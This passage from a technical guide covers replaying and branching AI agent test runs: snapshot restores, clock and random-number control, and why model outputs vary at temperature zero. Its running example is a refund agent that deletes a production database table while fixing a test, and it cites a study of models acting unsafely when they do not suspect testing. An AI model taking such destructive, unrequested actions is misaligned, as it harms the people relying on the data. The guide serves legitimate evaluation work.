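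Some evidence points in the other direction. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous tasks. However, the tasks that raised suspicion may have differed in other ways, and the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

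*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated users are too cooperative and that changing the simulator changes how often the agent succeeds.

Before changing anything, a tester should measure the effect by running the original agent with the simulated service and checking whether it deletes the table about as often as it did with the real service.

### The deleted table in two places

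If the database is in the sandbox, as it has been so far, the tester restores the files and processes from turn 40 into 149 separate copies, each with its own table. A deletion in one copy doesn't affect the others, so all 149 branches are valid for counting deletions, provided that calls to the payment company also get the same starting state in every branch. For example, each branch could have its own test account that contains only the refunds from turns 1 to 40.

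Now suppose the table is on a remote server that all the branches share. The original agent deleted it at turn 41, and restoring the sandbox doesn't bring it back. The agent's context still describes a table full of old rows, but its next query returns an error. No branch can delete the table, so the tester counts zero deletions in 149 branches and may conclude that the original deletion was a fluke.

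The tester could restore the table from a backup once and then run the branches one after another. With a deletion rate of 1 in 50, about three of the 149 branches should delete the table. But every branch after the first deletion would start without it, so on average only about 48 would start with the table in place, and the tester would report at most 1 deletion in 149. A branch that removes just the old rows would also spoil the later ones, because the test would then pass and the agent would have no reason to delete anything.

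Running the branches at the same time is no better, since one deletion would affect every branch still in progress.

| Location of the table | What the tester does | Valid branches |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Restores a separate copy for each branch | All |
| Shared server | Restores only the sandbox | None |
| Shared server | Puts the table back once, then runs branches in turn | Those up to and including the first that changes the database |
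| Shared server | Reverses each branch's changes before starting the next | All, if every change is reversible and nobody else uses the database |
| Shared server | Gives each branch its own database branch from turn 40 | All |
| Shared server | Uses recorded replies | Each one until its first call without a matching record |
| Either | Has the model write turn 41 but doesn't run its commands | All, but only for that turn |

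The last option is to sample only the model's next reply from the context at turn 40 and count how often it contains the command to delete the table. This needs no live service, but it misses branches in which the agent counts the rows first and deletes the table at turn 43.

### Choosing a remedy

Most agents use several kinds of service, and a test may need a different remedy for each.

| Service | Best remedy | Alternative | Signs of failure |
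|---|---|---|---|
| Database that the tester controls | Copy inside the snapshot | Database branches, or reversing actions with one branch at a time | Missing tables, rows from another branch |
| Remote database shared with other people | Database branch for each agent branch | Recorded or simulated replies | Data that changes without any action by the agent |
| Website | Copy inside the snapshot | Recorded pages | Missing pages, calls without a matching record |
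| File storage | Old versions, with a separate area for each branch | Copy of the files | Files newer than the branch point |
| Search, prices and other read-only data | Recorded replies | Simulator with access to real replies | Newer data, invented values |
| Payments | Separate test account for each branch | Recorded replies, then a simulator | Duplicate payments, payments missing from a later list |
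| Email and other messages | Outbox that the tester deletes | Simulated recipient | Second copy of a message, agent waiting for an answer |
| Login sessions and open connections | New login and connection before the model continues | None | Errors that the original agent never saw |
| Other people | Recorded answers, where the question is the same | Simulated user | Unusually cooperative answers |
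| Language models and package downloads | Repeat the request | Local copy of the package | Different model or package version |

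## Controlling clocks, random numbers and thread order after a restore

If the tester restores the refund sandbox an hour after the agent finished turn 40, the files, the database server and the payment company's test account will be as they were at the end of that turn. But programs in the sandbox may read a different time, draw the same random numbers in every branch, and run their threads in a different order.

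### Two kinds of clock

Linux offers programs several clocks, which Arch Linux's *clock_getres(2)* describes. The wall clock gives the date and time of day. An administrator can set it, and synchronisation software keeps correcting it. The monotonic clock counts the seconds since the machine started, leaving out any time it spent suspended. Nobody can set this clock, and it never goes backwards. (A variant called the boot-time clock includes the suspended time.)

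Programs use the wall clock for dates and times of day, such as a certificate's expiry or a nightly job. They normally use the monotonic clock for durations, such as a 30-second network timeout. Moving the wall clock forward affects a timer set for 11:00 but not one set for 30 seconds from now.

The clock readings a restored program gets depend on the kind of snapshot. CRIU restores processes onto a machine that is already running, so they read that machine's wall clock. If the restore happens an hour after the snapshot, the wall clock will be an hour ahead, and so will the monotonic clock if the machine is the same. A program that measures timeouts by comparing clock readings will then treat any timeout that had less than an hour left as expired.

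After a restore on a different machine, the monotonic clock could have any value. If a program sets a 30-second timeout on a machine that has been running for 30 days and is then restored on one that started yesterday, it will wait about 29 days for the timeout.

Firecracker, Amazon's software for small virtual machines, by default resumes a machine with its wall clock continuing from the time of the snapshot. If the machine was paused for an hour, no timeout fires, but its clock is an hour behind real time. In the forum post *Outdated System Time after Suspension* (2025), a customer of the hosting company Fly.io reported that Fly.io suspended a machine at 18:20 and woke it at 18:54, when its clock still read 18:20. The customer noticed because the application failed to decode a login token.

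Either kind of error can change what the refund agent does. If the wall clock jumps past 2 a.m., a nightly job might remove the old rows from the table, and the agent would then have no reason to delete the table. If the tester restores Tuesday's sandbox on Friday, the next test log will carry Friday's date while everything else in the agent's context is dated Tuesday. The agent may spend a few turns trying to explain the mismatch.

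### Letting time jump, shifting it or simulating it

The tester can let the clocks jump to the present. In a container, the wall clock does so anyway. In a virtual machine, someone has to correct the wall clock, and some ways of doing so also move the monotonic clock.

*How Prisma Compute Keeps Time Accurate in Long-Running Applications* (Orlenko, 2026) describes a small program inside the virtual machine that reads the host's time from a special device file and adjusts the wall clock by the difference. Reading the device takes microseconds and needs no network. *sync guest time on resume and snapshot of saved state* (Klocker, 2026) proposes a similar automatic correction for Proxmox, another system for running virtual machines. Setting the wall clock this way does not affect short timeouts.

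The host can also correct the clock. *KVM*, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, has an option that moves a restored machine's monotonic clock forward by the time since the save. Orlenko explains that the machine's wall clock is this monotonic clock plus a fixed offset. The option therefore moves both clocks, and the 30-second timeouts expire.

Thomas Gleixner, who maintains Linux's timekeeping code, argues that no such correction can be completely safe. The machine stops at an arbitrary instruction and gets no notice that it was paused. A program might check that a token is still valid, be paused for an hour, and then use the token without checking again. Saving between turns reduces this risk because the agent's own commands have finished, but the database server could still be in the middle of an operation.

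The second choice is to shift the clocks by an offset so that they continue from the snapshot. For containers, Linux does this with time namespaces, which give a group of processes its own clock offsets. In the 29-day example, the offset would be

30 days − 1 day = 29 days,

and the restored program would read 30 days, as before. CRIU's *Time namespace* dates support for this to version 3.14 of CRIU and version 5.6 of Linux. Linux man-pages' *time_namespaces(7)* adds that the offsets have to be in place before the first process enters the namespace.

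Time namespaces cover the monotonic and boot-time clocks but not the wall clock. Vagin and Safonov explain in *ns*, the change that added time namespaces to Linux, that a separate wall clock for each container would be complex and slow, and that they doubted its value. A container that CRIU restores on Friday will therefore show Friday's date, regardless of when it was saved.

A tester who needs Tuesday's date in a container can use library interposition. Most programs read the time through a shared library, and Linux can first load a replacement library that returns a different time. In *clock_gettime(MONOTONIC) changing after restore*, a 2015 discussion on CRIU's mailing list, a user who had fixed the monotonic clock this way pointed out that the replacement doesn't affect programs that contain their own copy of the library or call the kernel directly. Two programs in the same sandbox could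 then get different dates.

In a virtual machine, the tester can leave the wall clock at the saved time or set it to any date. A clock that doesn't match the real time can cause problems with live services outside the sandbox. For example, a website certificate issued on Thursday isn't valid yet in a sandbox where it is still Tuesday.

The third choice is virtual time, where the clock advances as the programs do work, for example by a fixed amount per million instructions. Nothing expires while the sandbox is paused, and a slow machine produces the same clock readings as a fast one. Every service that checks the time must run on the same virtual clock or have its replies replayed from a record.

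Some details change after a restore regardless of how the tester handles clocks. CRIU's *What can change after C/R* lists each process's start time, usage statistics and network socket identifiers. A comparison of the restored sandbox with the original should ignore these differences.

### Branches with the same random numbers

Programs also keep random numbers in memory, so every branch from one snapshot gets the same ones. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) lists request IDs and the one-time numbers used in encryption among values that should be unique but may repeat. For this reason, Firecracker's documentation describes resuming the same state more than once as insecure. The warning also covers a single restored copy if the original machine kept running after the snapshot, as it did in the refund run.

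The operating system has its own random number generator, and virtual machines have a mechanism for resetting it. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* defines a random 128-bit identifier that changes whenever someone clones a virtual machine or restores it to an earlier state. It stays the same when the machine merely pauses or restarts. According to Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, a restore works like this:

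1. Firecracker writes a new identifier into the virtual machine's memory and sends a notification.
2. Linux (from version 5.18) mixes the identifier into its generator and reseeds it at once.
3. From version 6.8, Linux then announces that it has finished, so that programs can wait until it is safe to ask for random numbers.

Linux reseeds its random number generator shortly after the machine resumes. Even before then, it mixes in timing data and, where available, output from a random number generator in the processor, so two branches don't get identical numbers. Firecracker's developers aren't sure the numbers differ enough for security, but a tester who only wants the branches to vary doesn't need that guarantee.

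The larger problem is that all random number generators other than the operating system's, and any identifiers already in memory, remain identical after cloning (Chalios, 2022, *#snapsafe*). For example, a generator that the refund service seeded at turn 5 will produce the same sequence in every branch. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises developers to draw random values from the operating system and to reset anything unique when a copy starts. AWS also provides a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that works with snapshots.

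CRIU snapshots and DeltaBox's forks leave the operating system running, so branches on one machine all draw from the system's random number generator and get different numbers. These snapshots and forks still copy each program's own generator, and they don't trigger a new identifier.

These copies can spoil a count of deletions. Imagine that the refund test picks a random customer, and that 3 customers in 10 cause it to fail. With separate random numbers, about 3 branches in 10 would see a failure. With copied numbers, the first test after the restore would pick the same customer in every branch, and the tester would learn about one customer 149 times. (The model's own random numbers are on the model server and need separate handling.)

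Copied random numbers can also cause collisions. If branches share a payment account and each generates the same reference for its first refund, the payment company will process one refund and ignore the others as repeats.

To repeat a run exactly, however, the tester needs the same random numbers, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found. Restoring a Firecracker machine can't reproduce them for programs that get random numbers from the operating system, because Linux produces different ones after every restore.

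Reusing the same random numbers also helps when testing one change. The tester can run branches in pairs, one with the new instruction and one without, and give both branches the same seed for the programs in the sandbox. If the test randomly picks an awkward customer, both branches get that customer, at least until the two agents start running different commands. Each pair should have a different seed so that the result doesn't depend on a single customer.

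### The order in which threads run

Two branches with identical clocks and random numbers can still differ because their threads may run in a different order. Meta (2022), introducing its deterministic testing tool Hermit, lists thread scheduling as one thing that makes a program's execution hard to repeat. A snapshot records where each thread had got to, but not which one the operating system will run next. Suppose the refund service uses one thread to record a refund and another to update the order's balance. A test that reads the balance between those two steps will fail, and the agent will see an error that it might not see in another branch.

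A tester estimating how often the agent deletes the table can leave this variation in, since it also occurs in ordinary use. The branches should run on similar machines under similar load, because a busy machine changes the order more often. To repeat a run exactly, the tester has to remove the variation.

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes how the debugger rr records and replays a program. It runs only one thread at a time and records the result of every request the program makes to the operating system, including clock readings and random numbers. It also records exactly when it switches between threads, using processor counters that measure how far the program has run. During the replay, it supplies the recorded results and switches threads at the same points, so the program goes through the same steps.

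Recording and replaying with rr took less than twice as long as running normally on important workloads with little parallelism. Programs that keep many processor cores busy slow down far more, because rr uses one core at a time. A perfectly parallel program that normally runs on eight cores would take at least eight times as long.

*OmniLink* (2026) checks programs with many simultaneous operations against a specification, and records every test run with rr. When a run breaks the specification, the developers replay it and stop at the moment the faulty operation began. They can find that moment by its timestamp because the replay returns the original clock readings. A tester could stop the database server the same way, just as it received the command to delete the table. The method worked on every system the developers evaluated, except for errors caused by one processor core's writes reaching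 another core late or out of order. Running one thread at a time prevents these errors.

But rr can't start a branch. During a replay it only copies the recorded effects of the program's disk operations into memory, without opening the program's files or carrying out the operations. If the agent issued a new command at turn 41, the command would have no real files to act on.

A deterministic hypervisor can do both. A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines, and a deterministic one makes everything inside the machine repeatable, down to the order of instructions. The testing company Antithesis sells one that runs a whole system on a single processor core. According to the FreeBSD Foundation, Antithesis places several containers inside one virtual machine, so the hypervisor could control the refund service, its database and a copy of the payment service.

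Antithesis says its hypervisor also takes snapshots, so a developer can go back to shortly before a crash, open a command line in the restored machine and try something else. The continuation is also deterministic, according to the company, given what the developer types. For an agent, the model's replies would take the place of the typing, and the harness would have to record the content and arrival time of each one. Antithesis makes up for the single core by running many copies in parallel, which helps with 149 branches but doesn't make any one of them faster.

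| Method | Wall clock | Monotonic clock | Random numbers | Thread order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU with a time namespace | Jumps to the present | Continues from the snapshot | Programs' own generators repeat | Varies |
| Library interposition | Any date, for programs that use the library | Any value, for the same programs | Unchanged, unless the tester replaces those functions too | Varies |
| Firecracker snapshot | Continues from the snapshot, or corrected | Continues, unless the correction moves it | Linux reseeds, programs' own generators repeat | Varies |
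| rr | As recorded | As recorded | As recorded | As recorded, but no branching |
| Deterministic hypervisor | Repeatable | Repeatable | Repeatable | Repeatable, on one core |

### Ten branches and a 15-minute token

In the refund example, suppose the refund service obtained a token from the payment company at 10:00 that was valid until 10:15. Turn 40 ended at 10:06, and the harness saved a Firecracker snapshot. At 11:06 the tester restores ten branches at once, each of which will run for about 70 seconds.

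In the original run, the token had nine minutes left at this point, so the agent never saw it expire. In the branches, the outcome depends on two clocks, because the refund service checks the token against the sandbox's clock and the payment company checks it against its own.

| Sandbox clock | Payment service | What happens to the old token |
|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | Live | The refund service sends it, and the payment company rejects it |
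| 11:06 | Live | The refund service finds that it has expired and requests a new one, if it can |
| 10:06 | Recorded replies, or a copy inside the sandbox on the same clock | Both sides accept it |

The first row shows Firecracker's default behavior. All ten agents would get an error that the original agent never saw, and some might start repairing the login code instead of the failing test.

The second row may work, but all ten branches request a token at the same moment. If they share an account and the payment company allows only one valid token per account, each new token cancels the previous one and nine branches fail.

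The third row is closest to the original run. It is also the best choice if the snapshot is several days old, because orders in the database won't pass the shop's refund deadline. It requires a copy of the payment service or a record that covers whatever the agents do next.

With the live test system, the tester can prepare the branches as follows:

1. Restore the ten machines, but don't query the model yet.
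2. Set each wall clock to 11:06 from inside the machine, which leaves the short timeouts alone.
3. Wait for Linux to reseed its generator. Then give the refund service and the test programs a different seed in each branch, and log the seeds.
4. Log in to a separate test account for each branch and replace the old token with a new one.
5. Check that the table is still there and that no scheduled job has started, then let the model continue.

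The new tokens expire at 11:21, and the branches should finish by about 11:08. If the tester ran the branches one after another instead, ten would take 11 minutes and 40 seconds and still finish before the tokens expire. A thirteenth branch would still be running when its token expired, so in a longer series the harness should request each token when its branch starts.

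## Why a model's output changes at temperature zero

The model's reply at turn 41 can change even at temperature zero in a perfectly restored sandbox, so the refund agent may act differently. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" at this setting. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* tested five hosted models on eight tasks, ten times each, with settings meant to make their outputs deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model consistently gave the same outputs.

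### Rounding and the order of addition

Models do their arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A computer that kept three digits could store 100 and 0.4 exactly, but it would round their sum, 100.4, to 100.

To choose the next token, the model calculates a score for every candidate, and at temperature zero the highest score wins. Suppose that at turn 41 the refund agent has written the start of a database command, and two candidates are close. SELECT, which would count the old rows, has a score of 101. The score of DROP, which would delete the table, is the sum of 100 and four contributions of 0.4. The exact total is 101.6, but the computer can reach two different results:

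- If it adds the contributions to 100 one at a time, it rounds back to 100 after every step. The total is 100, and SELECT wins.
- If it adds the four contributions first, it gets 1.6. Then 100 + 1.6 = 101.6, which it rounds to 102, and DROP wins.

Neither calculation involves chance, and neither is a mistake.

Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits, both orders give the same result. But the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order in both formats.

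A language model does this on a very large scale because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. GPU programs often add these products in FP32 and round to BF16 only at the end. This makes the differences smaller, but even a tiny one can still change which BF16 value a number rounds to.

### Why the order changes

A common explanation is that GPU threads race one another. A GPU can divide a sum among many cores, and if each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on which cores finish first. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order to thread scheduling.

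In September 2025, Horace He argued in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that races between GPU cores are not the usual cause. A GPU carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Some kernels let cores race, but the ones that generate text rarely need to. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones, and when a kernel has to split a sum between cores, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with little slowdown. He multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits each time.

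The order depends instead on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. He multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplied only the first row by that same matrix. The two results for that row differed, even though each calculation gives the same answer every time it runs. In a model server, the rows would come from different users' requests.

Batch size matters because kernels divide work so as to keep every core busy. Each core can work on whole sums when the batch is large. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add up the parts afterwards. In the three-digit example, one core could add the four contributions of 0.4 separately, which would raise the total from 100 to 102.

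If the same requests arrived in the same groups, the server would return the same replies. But the tester controls only one of those requests. Other people's requests change the load on the server, which changes the batch and therefore the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *DETENT* how two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, choose a kernel and its settings based on the current batch. For example, the batch can determine how many pieces a sum is split into, and the amount of data in the batch can determine how several GPUs combine their results. Even if each kernel treats a request the same way in every batch, switching kernels can change the rounding.

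The results of some operations can still depend on thread timing. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out that some matrix multiplication kernels combine partial sums in an order that depends on thread scheduling, and that the step in which several GPUs combine their results is often nondeterministic too. He's argument covers the most common kernels but not communication between GPUs.

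### What load does to replies

To test how much a server's output varies at temperature zero, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long.

The model's 1,000 completions included 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have come from later differences among the 992.

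With kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for He's explanation, at least on that server, because any other source of variation would have remained.

A different wording is harmless if the answer stays the same. Xin and colleagues tested whether answers change using GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They ran two models at temperature zero in SGLang with its standard settings and varied only the load, submitting 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, or all at once.

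| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed between loads. Outside that mode, the accuracy figures don't show most of the effect of load because some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. This matters to a tester investigating one failure, because the refund agent could delete the table when the server is quiet but not when it is busy, while its average score on a hundred other tasks stays the same.

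### Changes in hardware, software and precision

Besides load, the hardware can differ between the original run and a branch. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The largest variation came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, running in BF16 on the AIME'24 mathematics competition. Across the 12 setups, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

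The 9% figure is an extreme case because reasoning models write very long answers and AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. For the two models without long reasoning, the standard deviation stayed below 2 points on both tests.

Higher precision greatly reduced the variation. On AIME'24, the reasoning model's standard deviation fell from 9.15 points in BF16 to 5.74 in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision, and to zero in FP32. On MATH500, over 90% of its answers differed somewhere between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

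Large models don't fit on one GPU, so each matrix is often divided among several. For some multiplications, each GPU then calculates part of every sum, and the GPUs add their parts together. The number of GPUs can therefore change how the sums are rounded. In the three-digit example, suppose one GPU adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 and gets 100, while a second adds the other two contributions and gets 0.8. The total, 100.8, rounds to 101, which ties with SELECT. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs each time. The number of GPUs alone changed its AIME'24 accuracy by more than 4%. Using kernels whose results don't depend on the batch doesn't prevent these differences.

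The type of GPU can also change the output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the standard software chooses different kernels for different GPUs, and that each generation of NVIDIA's chips has its own undocumented way of adding numbers inside its matrix units. They ran three small models on four benchmarks in BF16, using A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. Depending on the model and benchmark, the output differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. On a single GPU type, changing the makeup of the batch altered at most 25% of outputs. However, the maximum batch size was always 32, so this figure probably understates the effect of changing load on a real server.

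Cooper and colleagues also found changes in output that looked like a hardware effect but came from the prompts. One model's prompt template inserts today's date, so runs on different days had different prompts, and up to 38% of outputs changed. A tester should therefore compare the exact prompts before attributing a change to the hardware's arithmetic.

Software updates can also change the kernels. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, among the causes. The paper also compares two programs for running the same model, vLLM and Hugging Face's library. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest differences between the two were about as big as those from storing part of the model's working memory in 8 bits instead of 16.

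In models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the output can also change because a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Zhang and colleagues note that a tiny change in the router's scores can send a token to entirely different experts, so the next calculation differs by far more than a rounding error. In some designs, each expert also has a limited capacity, so other people's requests can fill it up and could change the result even if the arithmetic were exact.

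With a hosted model, the tester usually can't see any of this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned varying token probabilities when sent the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks. It attributes such changes to other requests in the batch and to differences between machines, since successive requests are likely to go to different GPUs.

### Near-ties decide where outputs split

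Rounding changes almost every score slightly, but it changes the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it chose "have" instead.

Cooper and colleagues measured how common such near-ties are by taking the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million positions. If the gap is g, the first token is e^g times as probable as the second. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so the first token was typically at least 55 times as probable as the second. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, so the first token was at most 11% more probable.

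Moving to a different type of GPU in BF16 typically changed the gap between the top two tokens by 0.063. This is far too little to matter at most positions, but enough to change which token ranks first at some positions where the two were closest. As expected, the median gap where texts first split was only 0.125.

FP32 reduced the typical change to less than 0.00004, and the texts then differed on at most 0.51% of problems. Cooper and colleagues found no precision at which the risk disappears. For gaps below 0.1, the share of positions at risk is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding differences, so reducing those differences tenfold makes splits only about ten times rarer.

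Batch size seems to have a similar effect. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared replies from batches of different sizes with a fixed reference and found that 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens changed, counting only positions up to the first difference. In four of the five models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about 10% of the replacements ranked below the top 50, which a near-tie doesn't explain.

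Even a small chance per token adds up over a long reply. If each token changes with probability p, the chance that a reply of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.3%, this probability is 59% for a reply of 300 tokens and over 99.9% for one of 3,000 tokens. The increase with length helps explain why reasoning models vary so much. Cooper and colleagues used the same formula with their own estimates of p, and the median prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate.

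The formula simplifies by assuming that every token has the same chance of changing. With p = 0.3%, about a quarter of the Feynman completions should have changed within the first 102 tokens, but none did. Near-ties are probably rare at the start of a biography because few continuations are plausible there.

The split is sudden. Chu and colleagues compared the values that Llama-3.1-8B stores for earlier tokens and found that the differences stayed at a low, steady level until the first changed token, then jumped by a factor of more than 40. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, write that small errors accumulate as a model generates text. After the first changed token, the model is continuing a different text. An agent may also run a different command and get a different result, which widens the gap over later turns.

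### What token probabilities reveal

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined probabilities instead of text. They ran four models 50 times on each of four types of GPU, with different requests in the batch. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability.

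The difference comes from the way models turn scores into probabilities. With only two candidates and a gap of g between their scores, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

and a small change in g changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. A change of 0.063 therefore moves a probability of 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.06 points.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run's probabilities might be enough to estimate how sensitive a reply is. If the refund agent's log shows DROP at 48% and SELECT at 47%, the model could easily have chosen SELECT instead at temperature zero. If DROP had 99%, rounding at that token is very unlikely to explain the deletion, although an earlier near-tie in the same reply could have led the model towards a different command.

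The studies disagree about whether output varies more in large or small batches, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other requests on a single GPU and found that variation grew with batch size. Yuan and colleagues compared results from different numbers of GPUs and found more variation in smaller batches. A tester can't rely on either large or small batches to eliminate the variation.

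### Temperatures above zero

Some hosted models no longer allow temperature zero. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 changes the temperature from its default, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting the temperature can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. The tester then has to work with random sampling.

Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the rounding effect. Karvonen and colleagues explain that most current server programs sample by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and picking the highest total. Suppose the temperature is 1, SELECT has a score of 6.00 and DROP has 5.00. If the seed produces 0.70 for SELECT and 1.75 for DROP, the totals are 6.70 and 6.75, and the program picks DROP. With the same seed, widening the gap between the scores by 0.06 would make it pick SELECT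 instead. SELECT was 2.7 times as probable as DROP, but adding the random numbers brought their totals within 0.05 of each other.

Karvonen and colleagues recomputed each token of a model's output at temperature 1 with the same seed and got the same token more than 98% of the time. They supplied the original text before each token, so one mismatch could not cause others. At exactly 98% per token, only about 13% of 100-token replies would match from start to finish.

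Rounding matters much less for a tester who only wants to count deletions. If the model chooses DROP 2% of the time, a change of 0.063 in the gap moves that rate by about 0.12 percentage points. With 149 branches, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

Yuan and colleagues argue that BF16 makes sampled results less stable too, but their evidence is mixed. They measured how much average accuracy varied across six setups. On MATH500, with four runs per setup, all four models' scores varied more in BF16 than in FP32. On AIME'24, with 64 runs per setup, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. They attribute this reversal to the small number of problems, and note that averaging over enough runs can reduce the instability.

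## Making a model server return the same output every time

A model server can return different replies to the same prompt because other people's requests change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. A kernel is batch-invariant if it computes the same bits for a request whatever else is in the batch. If every kernel on the server is batch-invariant, and the software chooses kernels without regard to the batch, the refund agent's prompt at turn 41 will always produce the same reply at temperature zero.

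### Fixing the order of addition

Most operations in a language model work on each number separately, so the batch can't affect them. Thinking Machines Lab had to write new kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, which all add many numbers together.

Normalization rescales the numbers that represent a token, which requires the kernel to add up their squares. The batch-invariant kernel gives each token's row of numbers to a single core, which adds the squares in a fixed order. If there are more rows than cores, each core processes several rows in turn. With four rows and 100 cores, 96 cores would be idle. A standard kernel would then split each row among several cores, but the batch-invariant kernel leaves the 96 idle. This loses little time because such a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

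In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the grid of results into rectangular tiles, and one core computes all the sums in each tile. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy the 114 cores of one version of NVIDIA's H100. Standard software may then split each sum among several cores, or switch to smaller tiles and a different hardware instruction, which can add the numbers in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses the same configuration for every batch size.

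This made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library, in Thinking Machines Lab's tests. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a larger slowdown with the same kernels. On matrices from Llama-3.1-8B, cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion. The paper attributes the gap to the kernel not using splitting or newer hardware features.

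Attention is harder. For each new token, the kernel computes a weighted sum of values stored for all the earlier tokens in what is called the KV cache. When the text is long and the batch is small, standard kernels split the earlier tokens among several cores and combine the partial results. Suppose the refund agent's text is 1,000 tokens long. If the server needs four splits to keep its cores busy, each core handles 250 tokens. On a busier server, two splits of 500 might be enough, and the sums would round differently.

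Always using four equal splits would not solve the problem, because the boundaries between them could still differ between prefill and decode. During prefill, the server processes many known tokens at once, such as those in a prompt. During decode, it generates new tokens one at a time. If the model generates the 1,000th token itself, the boundaries fall after 250, 500 and 750 tokens. If the same token is part of a 1,200-token prompt, they fall after 300, 600 and 900.

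Thinking Machines Lab therefore fixes the size of the splits instead of their number.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal splits | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 300, 300, 300, 300 |
| Splits of 256 | 256, 256, 256, 232 | 256, 256, 256, 256, 176 |

With splits of 256 tokens, the boundaries before the 1,000th token fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, so the order of addition for that token stays the same.

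The kernel also has to treat cached and new tokens as one sequence. If it works in blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones take five blocks when processed separately (three plus two) but only four when processed together. Thinking Machines Lab's version writes the new tokens' values into the cache before attention starts, so the number of blocks no longer depends on how many of the tokens were already cached.

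### What the first versions cost

Thinking Machines Lab measured the overall slowdown by generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than standard vLLM. The lab had not put much effort into speed.

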